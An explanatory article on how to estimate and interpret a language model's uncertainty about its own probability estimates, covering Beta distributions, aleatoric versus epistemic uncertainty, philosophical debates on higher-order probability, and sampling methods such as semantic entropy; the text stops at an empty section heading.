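# Estimating a language model's uncertainty about its own estimates

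## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own estimate?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of the text it receives. People ask these models for estimates, such as the chance that a bill will pass, the chance that a diagnosis is right, or the population of a town. An estimate of a chance expresses first-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the outcome, which a single probability distribution can represent. Second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about uncertainty, is doubt about how much to trust the estimate itself.

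A gambler can give the same estimate for two coins and be less certain of one estimate than the other. The gambler has flipped the first coin many times and knows it is fair, or very nearly. The second came from a box of trick coins and may favour either side by any amount. The gambler puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 50% for both coins. For the first, this estimate is based on all those flips, and for the second, on having no reason to expect a bias towards heads rather than tails.

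Statisticians use a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability, to record what the two 50% figures leave out. Here that probability is p, the coin's long-run frequency of heads. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work like counts of heads and tails already seen. Its mean is a/(a+b). Each new head adds one to a, and each new tail adds one to b. Beta(50,50) suits the first coin and puts about 95% of its weight on values of p between 0.4 and 0.6. The U-shaped Beta(0.5,0.5) suits the trick coin and puts about 41% of its weight below 0.1 or above 0.9.

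Suppose each coin now lands heads once. The estimate for the first coin goes from 50/100 to 51/101, or about 0.505. The estimate for the second goes from 0.5/1 to 1.5/2, or 0.75. Both estimates started at 0.5 and the evidence was the same, but the second moved about fifty times as far as the first.

The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two outcomes, with one count per outcome. For an urn with balls of three colours, Dirichlet(1,1,1) and Dirichlet(100,100,100) both give each colour a one-in-three chance of being drawn. After a single red ball, the probability that the next is red rises to 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.336 under the second.

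### When the difference matters

Uncertainty about a probability doesn't affect the value of a single bet. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth p dollars if the true frequency of heads is p, so when p is uncertain, the ticket is worth the mean of p's possible values. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin whose bias is completely unknown with one that is certainly fair, and finds a probability of one half for both. The paper adds that Bayesians often use this argument to defend plain probabilities, since the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now. In practice, even when a model has second-order beliefs, they are usually averaged into a single distribution by the time of a decision, according to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

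The argument fails once a second flip matters. The chance of two heads in a row is the average of p², which is 0.2525 for the gambler's fair coin and 0.375 for the trick coin. For ten heads in a row, the chances are about 0.15% and 17.6%. Successive flips of the trick coin are correlated for the gambler because the first gives evidence about the rest. A forecast for one flip cannot express that correlation.

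*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a film recommender. A new viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first type is almost certain to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type is the reverse. Films 3 and 4 appeal moderately to both. If the recommender scores each film separately, it picks films 3 and 4, because a new viewer has a 62% chance of liking each of them and only a 50% chance for each of the others. But a viewer who gets films 3 and 4 has a more than one-in-ten chance of disliking both, while films 1 and 2 almost guarantee that the viewer likes one. Only a joint forecast for both films in a pair shows this difference.

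Uncertainty about one's own estimate also matters for learning. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a mystery coin that always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. Suppose a player collects a dollar for every head in 100 flips and may switch coins at any time. Flipping only the fair coin yields $50 on average. The better plan is to flip the mystery coin first, stay with it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. That yields $100 half the time and an average of $49.50 the other half, or about $75 overall. Both coins have the same 50% chance of paying on the first flip, so all the extra money comes from learning which way the mystery coin lands.

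Some experimental evidence beyond coins supports this. Osband and colleagues trained seven kinds of small neural network on artificial classification problems and measured how far their predictions fell from those of a predictor with full knowledge of the process. The errors were almost identical for one label at a time (0.122 to 0.130) but ranged from 0.947 to 1.375 for ten labels at once. Success in a task of repeated choices was closely related to the ten-label error but not significantly related to the one-label error. These were toy networks with two-number inputs, so the result supports the principle but is little guide to how any language model would score.

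A language model that can act often has to decide whether to look for more information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each source of uncertainty with its own remedy. If the request is ambiguous, the model should ask the user what they meant, and if it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer to someone else. A 50% estimate alone doesn't identify the source of uncertainty, so it doesn't show which remedy to use.

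### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses sentence probability to check whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a faulty one.

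A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. With no change to the model's training, the split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2.

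A model's answer distribution is the probability that it gives each distinct answer to a particular prompt at a particular temperature. We can estimate it by sampling the same prompt many times and counting different wordings of one answer together. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets aside the model's training and internals and treats its distribution over responses as the thing to measure.

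The other way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. The number it writes is its stated confidence, which is also sampled. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for instance, asked models for "exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1" at a temperature of 0.7, so a second request could have produced a different number. The two methods can also give different probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small open models on a hard exam with ten options per question, where they got 16 to 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to their answer tokens.

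The standard check on probabilities from either route is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Calibration is worth having, but it doesn't separate the two coins. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with X-rays. A model gives 50% to each of a large set of scans, as the chance that the bone needs a cast, and half of the patients do turn out to need one. Perhaps every scan in the set is truly ambiguous. Or perhaps half are clear cases for a cast and half are clear cases against, and the model is unable to sort them. It is perfectly calibrated either way. (Second-order calibration, a stricter standard, also requires the variance that a model reports around its 50% to match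 the real variance among those scans.)

### Splitting the total

In machine learning, the two situations are called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety or chance in the outcomes and would remain even for a perfect predictor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but could look up the word and learn that it means head, while no reference book could tell them how the coin will land.

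These terms don't correspond exactly to first-order and second-order. The 50% on "kichwa" is a first-order probability because it is about the answer, but all the uncertainty in it is epistemic. With the trick coin, a single 50% includes both kinds of uncertainty.

The usual way to measure how much of each uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A 50/50 outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 outcome about 0.47, and a certain one 0. The split then reads:

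H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction) + mutual information

Both averages are over the second-order distribution, the distribution of candidate values of p. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the true p. The remainder, the mutual information, is the epistemic uncertainty. It equals how much we would expect to learn about p from observing one outcome.

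For a coin known to be exactly fair, the average prediction is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The only candidate is p = 0.5, whose entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and we learn nothing about the coin by flipping it. Osband's mystery coin also has an average prediction of 50/50 and a total of 1 bit. But its two candidates, p = 0 and p = 1, each have zero entropy, so the expected entropy is 0. The full bit is therefore epistemic, and we can determine which candidate is correct with one flip.

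A second version of the split uses variance. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) write total uncertainty as m(1−m), where m is the average of the predictions p. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1−p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p. In the table below, every row gives heads a 50% chance and has a total entropy of 1 bit.

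| Belief about p | Chance of two heads | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.2525 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| Beta(1,1), all values equally likely | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.083 |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 0.375 | 0.557 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The bottom row is a problem because someone who has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities arguably knows more about it than someone who thinks any bias equally likely, yet the mutual information is 1 bit for the first person and 0.279 for the second. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use this case to argue that the field has no agreed concept of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who define it as disagreement among the candidates call the either-or belief maximally uncertain,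 while those who define it by how many candidates remain consider its uncertainty close to zero.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) likewise criticizes mutual information for not being largest under complete ignorance, and adopts the variance version as free of such faults. If complete ignorance means the flat distribution, though, variance isn't largest there either, as the last column of the table shows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted this weakness. It seems more sensible to treat both as measures of how much the candidates disagree about the next outcome, which is what someone deciding whether to flip again needs to know. They are poor measures of ignorance in general.

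The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the situation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes of data can overlap too much to tell apart when a learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees two, so uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty from an ambiguous question is irreducible for a model that must answer at once but reducible for one that may ask what the user meant. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, avoid the older pair of terms because researchers still dispute what they mean for language models. They use "first-order" and "second-order" uncertainty instead, but limit "first-order" to ambiguity in the question itself, which is narrower than the sense used here.

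For a coin, the Beta distribution supplies the candidate probabilities, but a standard neural network yields only one set of probabilities and, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, "no information about the confidence in these probabilities". The common workaround is to train several networks and treat each one's prediction as a candidate, but this works imperfectly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison across many methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two numbers carried nearly the same information. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace part of the problem to arithmetic. When a small set of networks is highly confident, some combinations of the two quantities cannot occur, and the epistemic one has to be smaller. In their image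 classifiers, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks.

### Three meanings of a model's uncertainty about its estimate

Papers on language models use the phrase for at least three measurable things.

One meaning is a distribution over the true probability, like the Beta distributions above. This is clear enough for a coin, whose true probability is a long-run frequency. A bill that comes to a vote once has no long-run frequency, and philosophers dispute whether a probability of a probability then refers to anything. *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties*, a forum post, offers two everyday readings: a forecast of how far one's estimate would move with more information, or a guess at the number an ideal reasoner would give. The first is easier to test, because one can check whether new information moves the estimate to 0.505 or to 0.75.

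Another is the report spread, which is how much a model's estimates vary when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Researchers often treat it as noise to remove. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for each probability five times and averages the answers into a single belief. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses and very little between repeats. This is good evidence that the model's forecasts are stable but much weaker evidence that they are well founded, because a model that writes "50%" every time for a coin of unknown bias also has a report spread of zero.

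The last is the stated width, a range that the model writes around its number when asked for one. For a probability, the range might be "between 20% and 80%". Yang and colleagues use these probability intervals to distinguish a model that has no idea which answer is right from one that has reason to think two answers are equally likely. For a quantity, the range might be a lower and an upper limit on a town's population. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) collected these quantity ranges on rough estimation questions. Ranges that models gave as 95% certain contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

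That test was possible only because the estimates were quantities. Someone can look up a town's population and check whether the stated range contains it, and repeating this for a few hundred towns shows whether the ranges tend to be too wide or too narrow. No one can look up the true probability of a single event. We can observe only whether the event happened, and either result is compatible with any range other than exactly 0% or exactly 100%. A model's success with ranges for populations therefore doesn't by itself show that its ranges for probabilities mean anything.

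## Is there a fact about how sure a language model is of its estimate?

If someone reports that a model gives a probability of 50% but that the model is unsure of this estimate, they are making two claims, and it isn't obvious what would make the second one true. Statisticians and philosophers argued about the same question for people decades before language models existed. Much of that argument also applies to models, but nobody in it doubted that people have beliefs, and it is possible to doubt that models do.

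### Probabilities of probabilities

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. When their probabilities contradict each other, he observed, they keep the ones they feel sure of and give up the rest. He complained that neither his own theory nor "any other device known to me" made this feeling less vague. He thought the difficulties with second-order probabilities were insurmountable, though he found the idea tempting. If an event's probability is uncertain, averaging its possible values gives a single probability again, which is what second-order probabilities were supposed to avoid. Second-order probabilities also seem to need third-order ones, and so on in an endless hierarchy that is very hard to interpret.

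Another complaint is that higher-order probabilities mean nothing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) sets out this complaint and then answers it in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, which dates from 1987. The outcome of a single event can't confirm that its probability was 0.5. If a probability is instead a reading on a mental thermometer that measures how certain we are of a proposition, it is unclear how the thermometer could measure its own readings.

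The point about averages holds for a single bet but not for a series, as the gambler's two coins showed. Savage recognized this, noting that a person can be sure that a penny has a 50% chance of heads on the first toss while being convinced that it always falls the same way. He thought the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had already explained such cases without second-order probabilities. Suppose that a person's probability for any series of flips, however long, depends only on how many heads and tails are in it. De Finetti proved that her probabilities are then exactly what they would be if the coin had a fixed, unknown bias and she held some distribution over it. A Beta distribution can therefore compactly express first-order beliefs about whole series of flips without implying that an unknown probability exists in the world.

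This also stops the regress, at least for events that repeat. Someone who can't decide between two Beta distributions for a coin's bias can give each a weight of one half. The mixture is itself a distribution over the bias, and it gives every series of flips the same probability as the two weighted distributions together. So a third-order distribution can be replaced by a second-order one without loss, but a single number can't replace the second-order distribution in the same way.

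*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) gives a better version of the worry. If the first-order probability is uncertain, why treat the distribution over it as certain, when a small error in that distribution can also change a decision? The question about where the numbers come from is fair, but it applies to first-order probabilities too.

### How the estimate would move

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended higher-order probabilities as a way to describe how beliefs change. *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg (Kyburg 2013), illustrates the idea with someone who puts the chance that a woman in a blue suit will choose a blue tie at 0.8, but is at most 50% confident in that judgement. The low confidence means that the person is willing to revise the 0.8. Kyburg adds that higher-order probabilities are at least mathematically respectable,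 because Chaim Gaifman had given them a formal semantics that separates them from first-order ones.

Kyburg argued that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, though he allowed that they might sometimes save computation. Anyone who has a distribution over candidate probabilities can combine it with the events themselves into one joint distribution. That person's estimate for an event must then equal the average of the candidates, because otherwise a bettor could take advantage of that person.

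Pearl reaches the same conclusion through a more useful approach, which he takes from de Finetti. Being unsure of a probability means knowing of fairly likely contingencies that would change it substantially. In his example, a football fan's estimate depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the field is dry, and whether the players get a bonus. Across the eight combinations, the fan's estimated chance of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Weighted by how likely each combination is, the average is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.078. When the fan learns that the star will play and a weather report makes a wet field more likely, the estimate rises only to 0.556, but the standard deviation falls to 0.063. The fan doesn't need to specify a second-order distribution separately, because the first-order model already contains one.

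The difficulty is deciding which contingencies count. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing it would raise the estimated probability of heads for a fair coin from 50% to 100%, but learning that the bell exists doesn't make anyone less sure that the coin is fair. He therefore excludes the consequences of an event and counts only its direct causes, along with other possible causes of whatever we have already observed. This rule gives sensible answers, but it makes confidence depend on how someone draws the causal model, which Pearl accepts. For example, if the model included the physics of each toss, the uncertainty about almost every coin flip would come from missing information.

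The physicist E. T. Jaynes kept the second-order distribution and gave it a job. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he describes a reasoning robot that has to go back over everything it has learned, which takes longer as it grows older. People remember their conclusions and forget the details. To give the robot the same ability, Jaynes introduces a proposition A_p for each number p between 0 and 1, and defines it by its effect:

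P(A | A_p, E) = p, whatever the other evidence E

The robot's beliefs about which A_p holds form the A_p distribution. Its mean is the probability of A, and its width affects how far new evidence will move that probability. For a coin, two Beta parameters can replace the record of a hundred flips. The meaning of an A_p is harder to state for a question that has one answer. If A is that Mars once had life, A_0.3 is supposed to hold the probability at 0.3 regardless of new evidence, but a fossil would surely move it. So Jaynes, like Pearl, needs a rule about which evidence counts.

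These writers can all accept that a person's estimate would move by some amount if they learned a particular fact. They mostly disagree about whether to record that in a separate distribution or leave it implicit in a larger model. For a language model, nobody has written down that larger model, but anyone can add a fact to the prompt and ask again to see how far its estimate moves.

### Sets instead of distributions

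Some theorists think that using a second-order distribution assumes too much knowledge. Someone with even a flat distribution over a coin's bias must assign a probability of exactly one in three to two heads in a row. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi preferred sets of probabilities, with no weights on the members. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, trace both theories to de Finetti's work on betting. In an early version by Cedric Smith, a person names a lower and an upper probability, bets on the event at prices below the lower one, bets against it at prices above the upper one, and may abstain in between.

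De Finetti and Savage answered Smith in 1962 with an example about tickets. In the modern retelling, a hundred tickets cost 1, 2, and so on up to 100 euros, and each pays 100 euros if an event happens. Another hundred, at the same prices, pay 100 euros if it doesn't. Someone with a probability of 0.63 buys 63 of the first kind and 37 of the second. Someone with an interval from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and ends up 90 euros worse off than the first person, whether or not the event happens.

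Vicig and Seidenfeld call the assumed buying rule myopic, and the arithmetic supports them. The 54-euro ticket on the event and the 28-euro ticket against it together cost 82 euros and are certain to pay 100. The interval-holder misses this gain by judging each ticket alone. Someone who considered the two together would buy both without needing a more precise probability.

A more serious problem for testing a model is that a wide set of distributions may predict nothing. If the set contains all Beta distributions, then after one head, or even a thousand, some members still give the next head a probability near 0% and others near 100%. An interval can be an honest way to admit ignorance, but it implies nothing about learning unless the set is limited in some way.

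De Finetti thought that an interval describes what we have failed to find out about a person's opinion. His view assumes that the person has a definite opinion, just as a triangle has a definite area even when we know only its longest and shortest sides and can therefore only bound the area.

### Does a model have a confidence to measure?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief in propositions. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, since many of them want models to be honest about their own internal states. This doesn't settle whether the credences exist. The best evidence they find is that a small network trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that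 the model holds information about truth, but it doesn't show that the information works like a belief or comes in degrees.

They then argue that the usual measurements might fail even if credences do exist:

- **Stated confidence** is one random draw from several numbers the model could have written.
- **Repeated sampling** depends on settings that the user chooses. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 samples, a lower temperature could make it 100. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and sampling from the full distribution, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees a link between the resulting frequencies and a credence.
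- **Token probabilities** belong to words. A model that puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" has no obvious single degree of belief, and rewording the question can change both figures.

The first of these objections is the weakest because, as Keeling and Street acknowledge, someone can ask many times and see where the numbers cluster. The last is harder to answer, because the small open models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* stated confidences well above the probabilities of their answer tokens, and the two figures can't both be the model's confidence in its answer. The model may still have such a confidence, since one of the two methods may be measuring something else.

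### What token probabilities are probabilities of

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues that token probabilities measure something other than the model's certainty. Take a coin with a 60% chance of heads. If a model continues a story about a toss, its probability for "heads" should match how often people write "heads" in such stories. If a user asks the model to predict the toss, it should say heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. If it said heads in 60% of samples and tails in the rest, it would be right only 52% of the time. So a token probability of 100% can be ideal for that prompt without showing how certain the model is. The correct response is 60% only if the user asks for the probability itself.

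The stages of training pull token probabilities towards these different targets. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the training text, which is a biased record of events. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models describe bananas as green too often, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Fine-tuning on example answers moves the target to helpful responses. Reinforcement learning then scores individual responses, and the average score would be highest if the model put all its probability on the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so the final distribution is a compromise between scoring well and staying close to that model. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers make a category error when they find token probabilities higher than accuracy and call it overconfidence.

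They propose having the model write probabilities in its answer. They call this "second-order prediction", although the number is about the event and so expresses first-order uncertainty. In the conference abstract they call it "the only theoretically sound method", but in the preprint they make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. The preprint's weaker claim is easier to defend. If answers with a token probability of 90% are right 70% of the time, a user can learn to read 90% as 70% on similar questions. The argument rules out taking token probabilities at face value, but they may still be useful evidence.

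Wagner and Abend concede that written probabilities are often badly calibrated, and attribute this to flaws in the model's knowledge or reasoning. But the model also learned to produce those numbers from text. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A model can report its estimate faithfully only if it has one and training rewards it for reporting that estimate. Scoring written probabilities against outcomes would reward such reports, but pretraining scores them against what somebody wrote.

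Imitation may not matter for first-order forecasts. If a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a user can act on them even if the model is imitating what people write. Imitation matters more for second-order claims, which are about how sure the model is of its estimate. A model may write "I'm very unsure of this figure" about a trick coin because people write that about trick coins, even though evidence would move its estimate no more than it would for a fair coin. A user can test this by showing the model some flips of each coin and comparing how far its estimates move.

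### Uncertainty as what more information would change

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose that it should cover any uncertainty that an experiment can reduce. For a language model, an experiment can be as simple as adding context to the prompt, such as a clarification or a retrieved document. With x for the question, Y for the answer, C for the added context and H for entropy, the reducible part is:

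H(Y | x) − average over C of H(Y | x, C)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Georgia and gives Tbilisi and Atlanta equal probability, which is 1 bit of entropy. If it becomes certain once the user says which Georgia they mean, the average entropy after clarification is 0, so clarification can remove the whole bit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that earlier researchers computed this removable entropy for ambiguous questions and called it aleatoric, even though they proposed to reduce it by asking the user.

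This definition needs no access to a model's parameters and fits with Pearl's account of contingencies. It has the same problem as the bell example, because if C can be the result of a coin toss, the uncertainty about a fair coin is entirely epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on which experiments are available, but Pearl gives a case against tying it to availability. A doctor uses the clinic's records to estimate that a patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, and further questions could change that estimate. If another patient refuses to answer any questions, the doctor can't get more information but isn't any surer of the 10%. It seems better to ask how specified information would change the estimate, whether or not anyone can get it.

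The formula also assumes that the model's answers are coherent, meaning that its answer distribution without context is the average of its distributions with each possible context. If so, the expected reduction in uncertainty can't be negative. But a language model produces each distribution from a separate prompt, and nothing guarantees that they are coherent. If it gives 90% to one of two answers with no context and 50% with every context, the "reducible" uncertainty is about −0.53 bits. A negative result means that the model's answers don't come from one set of beliefs about the question, so the formula isn't measuring ignorance.

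### What a second-order claim must predict

A claim that a model is unsure of its estimate becomes testable when it predicts how the estimate will respond to particular evidence. For repeatable events, the prediction can be exact. Let m be the estimate and v the variance of the second-order distribution. The chance of two successes in a row is m² + v, so after one success the estimate must be:

m + v/m

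With m = 0.5 and v = 0.05, seeing one head should move the estimate to 0.6. If the model's estimate moves only to 0.51, then v = 0.05 was the wrong description of the model's uncertainty, even if it would have been a sensible level of uncertainty to have about the coin.

One observation can't reveal the whole distribution. Pearl describes a defective machine that makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The chance of heads starts at 50% and rises to 99% after one head. If the next flip is a tail, the coin must be fair, so the chance returns to 50% and stays there whatever the later flips show. The estimate is 50% both before the first flip and after the tail, but only the later estimate is firm. A model fails to distinguish the two if it reports the same doubt about both, or if its later estimate changes after another head.

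For a single event, the claim has to name the contingencies. Someone could ask a model how likely Pearl's team is to win and how likely each contingency is, then ask for the chance of a win again under each of the eight combinations of contingencies. The spread of those eight answers can be compared with any range the model gave at the start. Under Kyburg's constraint, their weighted average should also match the model's original estimate. If the average is far from that estimate, no second-order distribution over those contingencies fits the model's answers, so the question of how wide the distribution is has no answer.

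Such a pattern falls short of a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. But it is a fact about the model, and it is enough for someone deciding whether to look for more evidence. A claim that the model is unsure must also predict what won't change its estimate. If news about the colour of the team bus changes the estimate as much as news about the team's star player, the change shows that the model is suggestible, but it is poor evidence that the model was unsure.

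## What can sampled answers reveal, and what can they not?

A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Sometimes this is the only option. Many companies let users see a model's answers but not its token probabilities or internal activity, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

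### What repeated runs establish

If an experimenter asks a model the same question in many separate conversations, with the same wording and settings, each answer is an independent draw from the model's answer distribution. As the number of runs grows, the share that give a particular answer approaches that answer's probability. For an answer with a probability of 50%, the measured share is typically off by about 9 percentage points after 30 runs and by 1.6 points after 1,000. This error reflects the experimenter's uncertainty about the model, and more runs can make it arbitrarily small.

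Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if two different values of it could never produce exactly the same observations. Repeated runs make the answer distribution identifiable, but they don't do the same for a second-order distribution. To see why, imagine asking two models whether a bill will pass:

- The settled model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on every run.
- The divided model begins each run by picking one of two opposite views at random. Under one view it gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and under the other, 10%. It picks afresh on the next run.

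The divided model's chance of answering "yes" on any run is:

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

The runs are independent, so any particular series of n answers has a probability of (½)ⁿ under both models. Even a million answers therefore can't help tell the models apart. The same would be true if the two views gave 60% and 40%, or 100% and 0%, because with one answer per run, only the average of the views affects the probability of each answer.

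If the divided model answered twice while holding the same view, its two answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for the settled model. Separate runs can't show this difference because the divided model picks its view again before each answer.

A real model could behave like the divided one. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a few randomly drawn words near the start could commit a model to one side. A user who sees only the final answers couldn't tell whether this had happened.

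Sampling also doesn't show how an estimate would change with new evidence. Two models that each say "heads" in half of all runs could respond to learning that one flip landed heads as differently as the gambler did with the two coins. Samples from the original prompt couldn't predict this difference, because a model's answers to one prompt don't mathematically constrain its answers to a longer one.

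### Semantic entropy

Measuring how much answers vary requires a way to decide which answers are the same. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, the best-known sampling method, samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. A smaller language model usually does the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other.

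Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" six times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" twice. The entropy of the three strings is 1.37 bits. After grouping, the split is 80 to 20 and the entropy is 0.72 bits. (Some versions weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of counting them.)

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and *Nature* published a version of it in 2024. By 2026 it had become a standard baseline that newer methods often beat. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their main measure was AUROC, here the chance that a method assigns higher confidence to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On open-ended questions, with five samples each, semantic entropy averaged 0.761, while the best sampling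 method, which checks a chosen answer against the other samples, averaged 0.783.

Asking the model to list several candidate answers with a probability for each, plus one for "none of the above", did better than both. This approach averaged 0.771 from a single response and 0.825 when Wang and Zhang combined five. Researchers still compare new sampling methods with the original semantic entropy. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, semantic entropy scored between 0.665 and 0.831 on an older model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, depending on the dataset.

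The result also depends on the sampling temperature. The 80/20 split above has an entropy of 0.72 bits at temperature 1, but it would be 0.32 bits at temperature 0.5 and 0.92 bits at temperature 2, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats the randomness of sampling as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous questions and missing knowledge.

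Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty the variation represents. Many use semantic entropy to find questions where a model lacks knowledge, which makes it a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) labels the variation among one model's answers aleatoric. The usual entropy split gives the same result, because a single fixed model supplies only one candidate distribution, so the mutual information is always zero. But if a model knows no Swahili and guesses 50/50 on "kichwa", the split wrongly classifies the entire bit of entropy as aleatoric.

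### The same answers can be perfect or badly wrong

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this dispute has no solution within the samples themselves. They compare the model's answer distribution, p, with the true answer distribution, p\*, which gives the real frequencies of the correct answers. Their measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

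KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\*ᵢ log₂(p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

The gap between the model's distribution of answers and the actual one is zero when the two match, and grows as the model gives less probability to common answers. Tomov and colleagues call this gap epistemic uncertainty. "Epistemic error" is a better name, because the gap measures how wrong the model is, regardless of how uncertain it is.

In their proof, a model assigns any probability distribution p to K possible answers. The true distribution could also be p, in which case every logarithm is log 1 and the error is zero. Or the only correct answer could be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, in which case the error is −log₂ of that probability. The lowest of K probabilities that add up to 1 can't be more than 1/K, so the error in this case is at least log₂ K.

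For a 50/50 split between two answers, the error could therefore be 0 bits or 1 bit. For a 90/10 split, it could be 0 or 3.3 bits. Semantic entropy and any other score computed only from p have the same value for a given split, whatever the error is.

Combining several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because models can disagree as much as possible even when the average of their predictions is exactly right. This happens when three models are each certain of a different answer and the three answers are equally common.

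The proof concerns what is possible, so p may still be informative when we know something about the questions. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a true distribution that we know is almost uniform. A model with low entropy would then have to be wrong, and high entropy would be a good sign. The problem arises when we don't know how much real variety to expect.

### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

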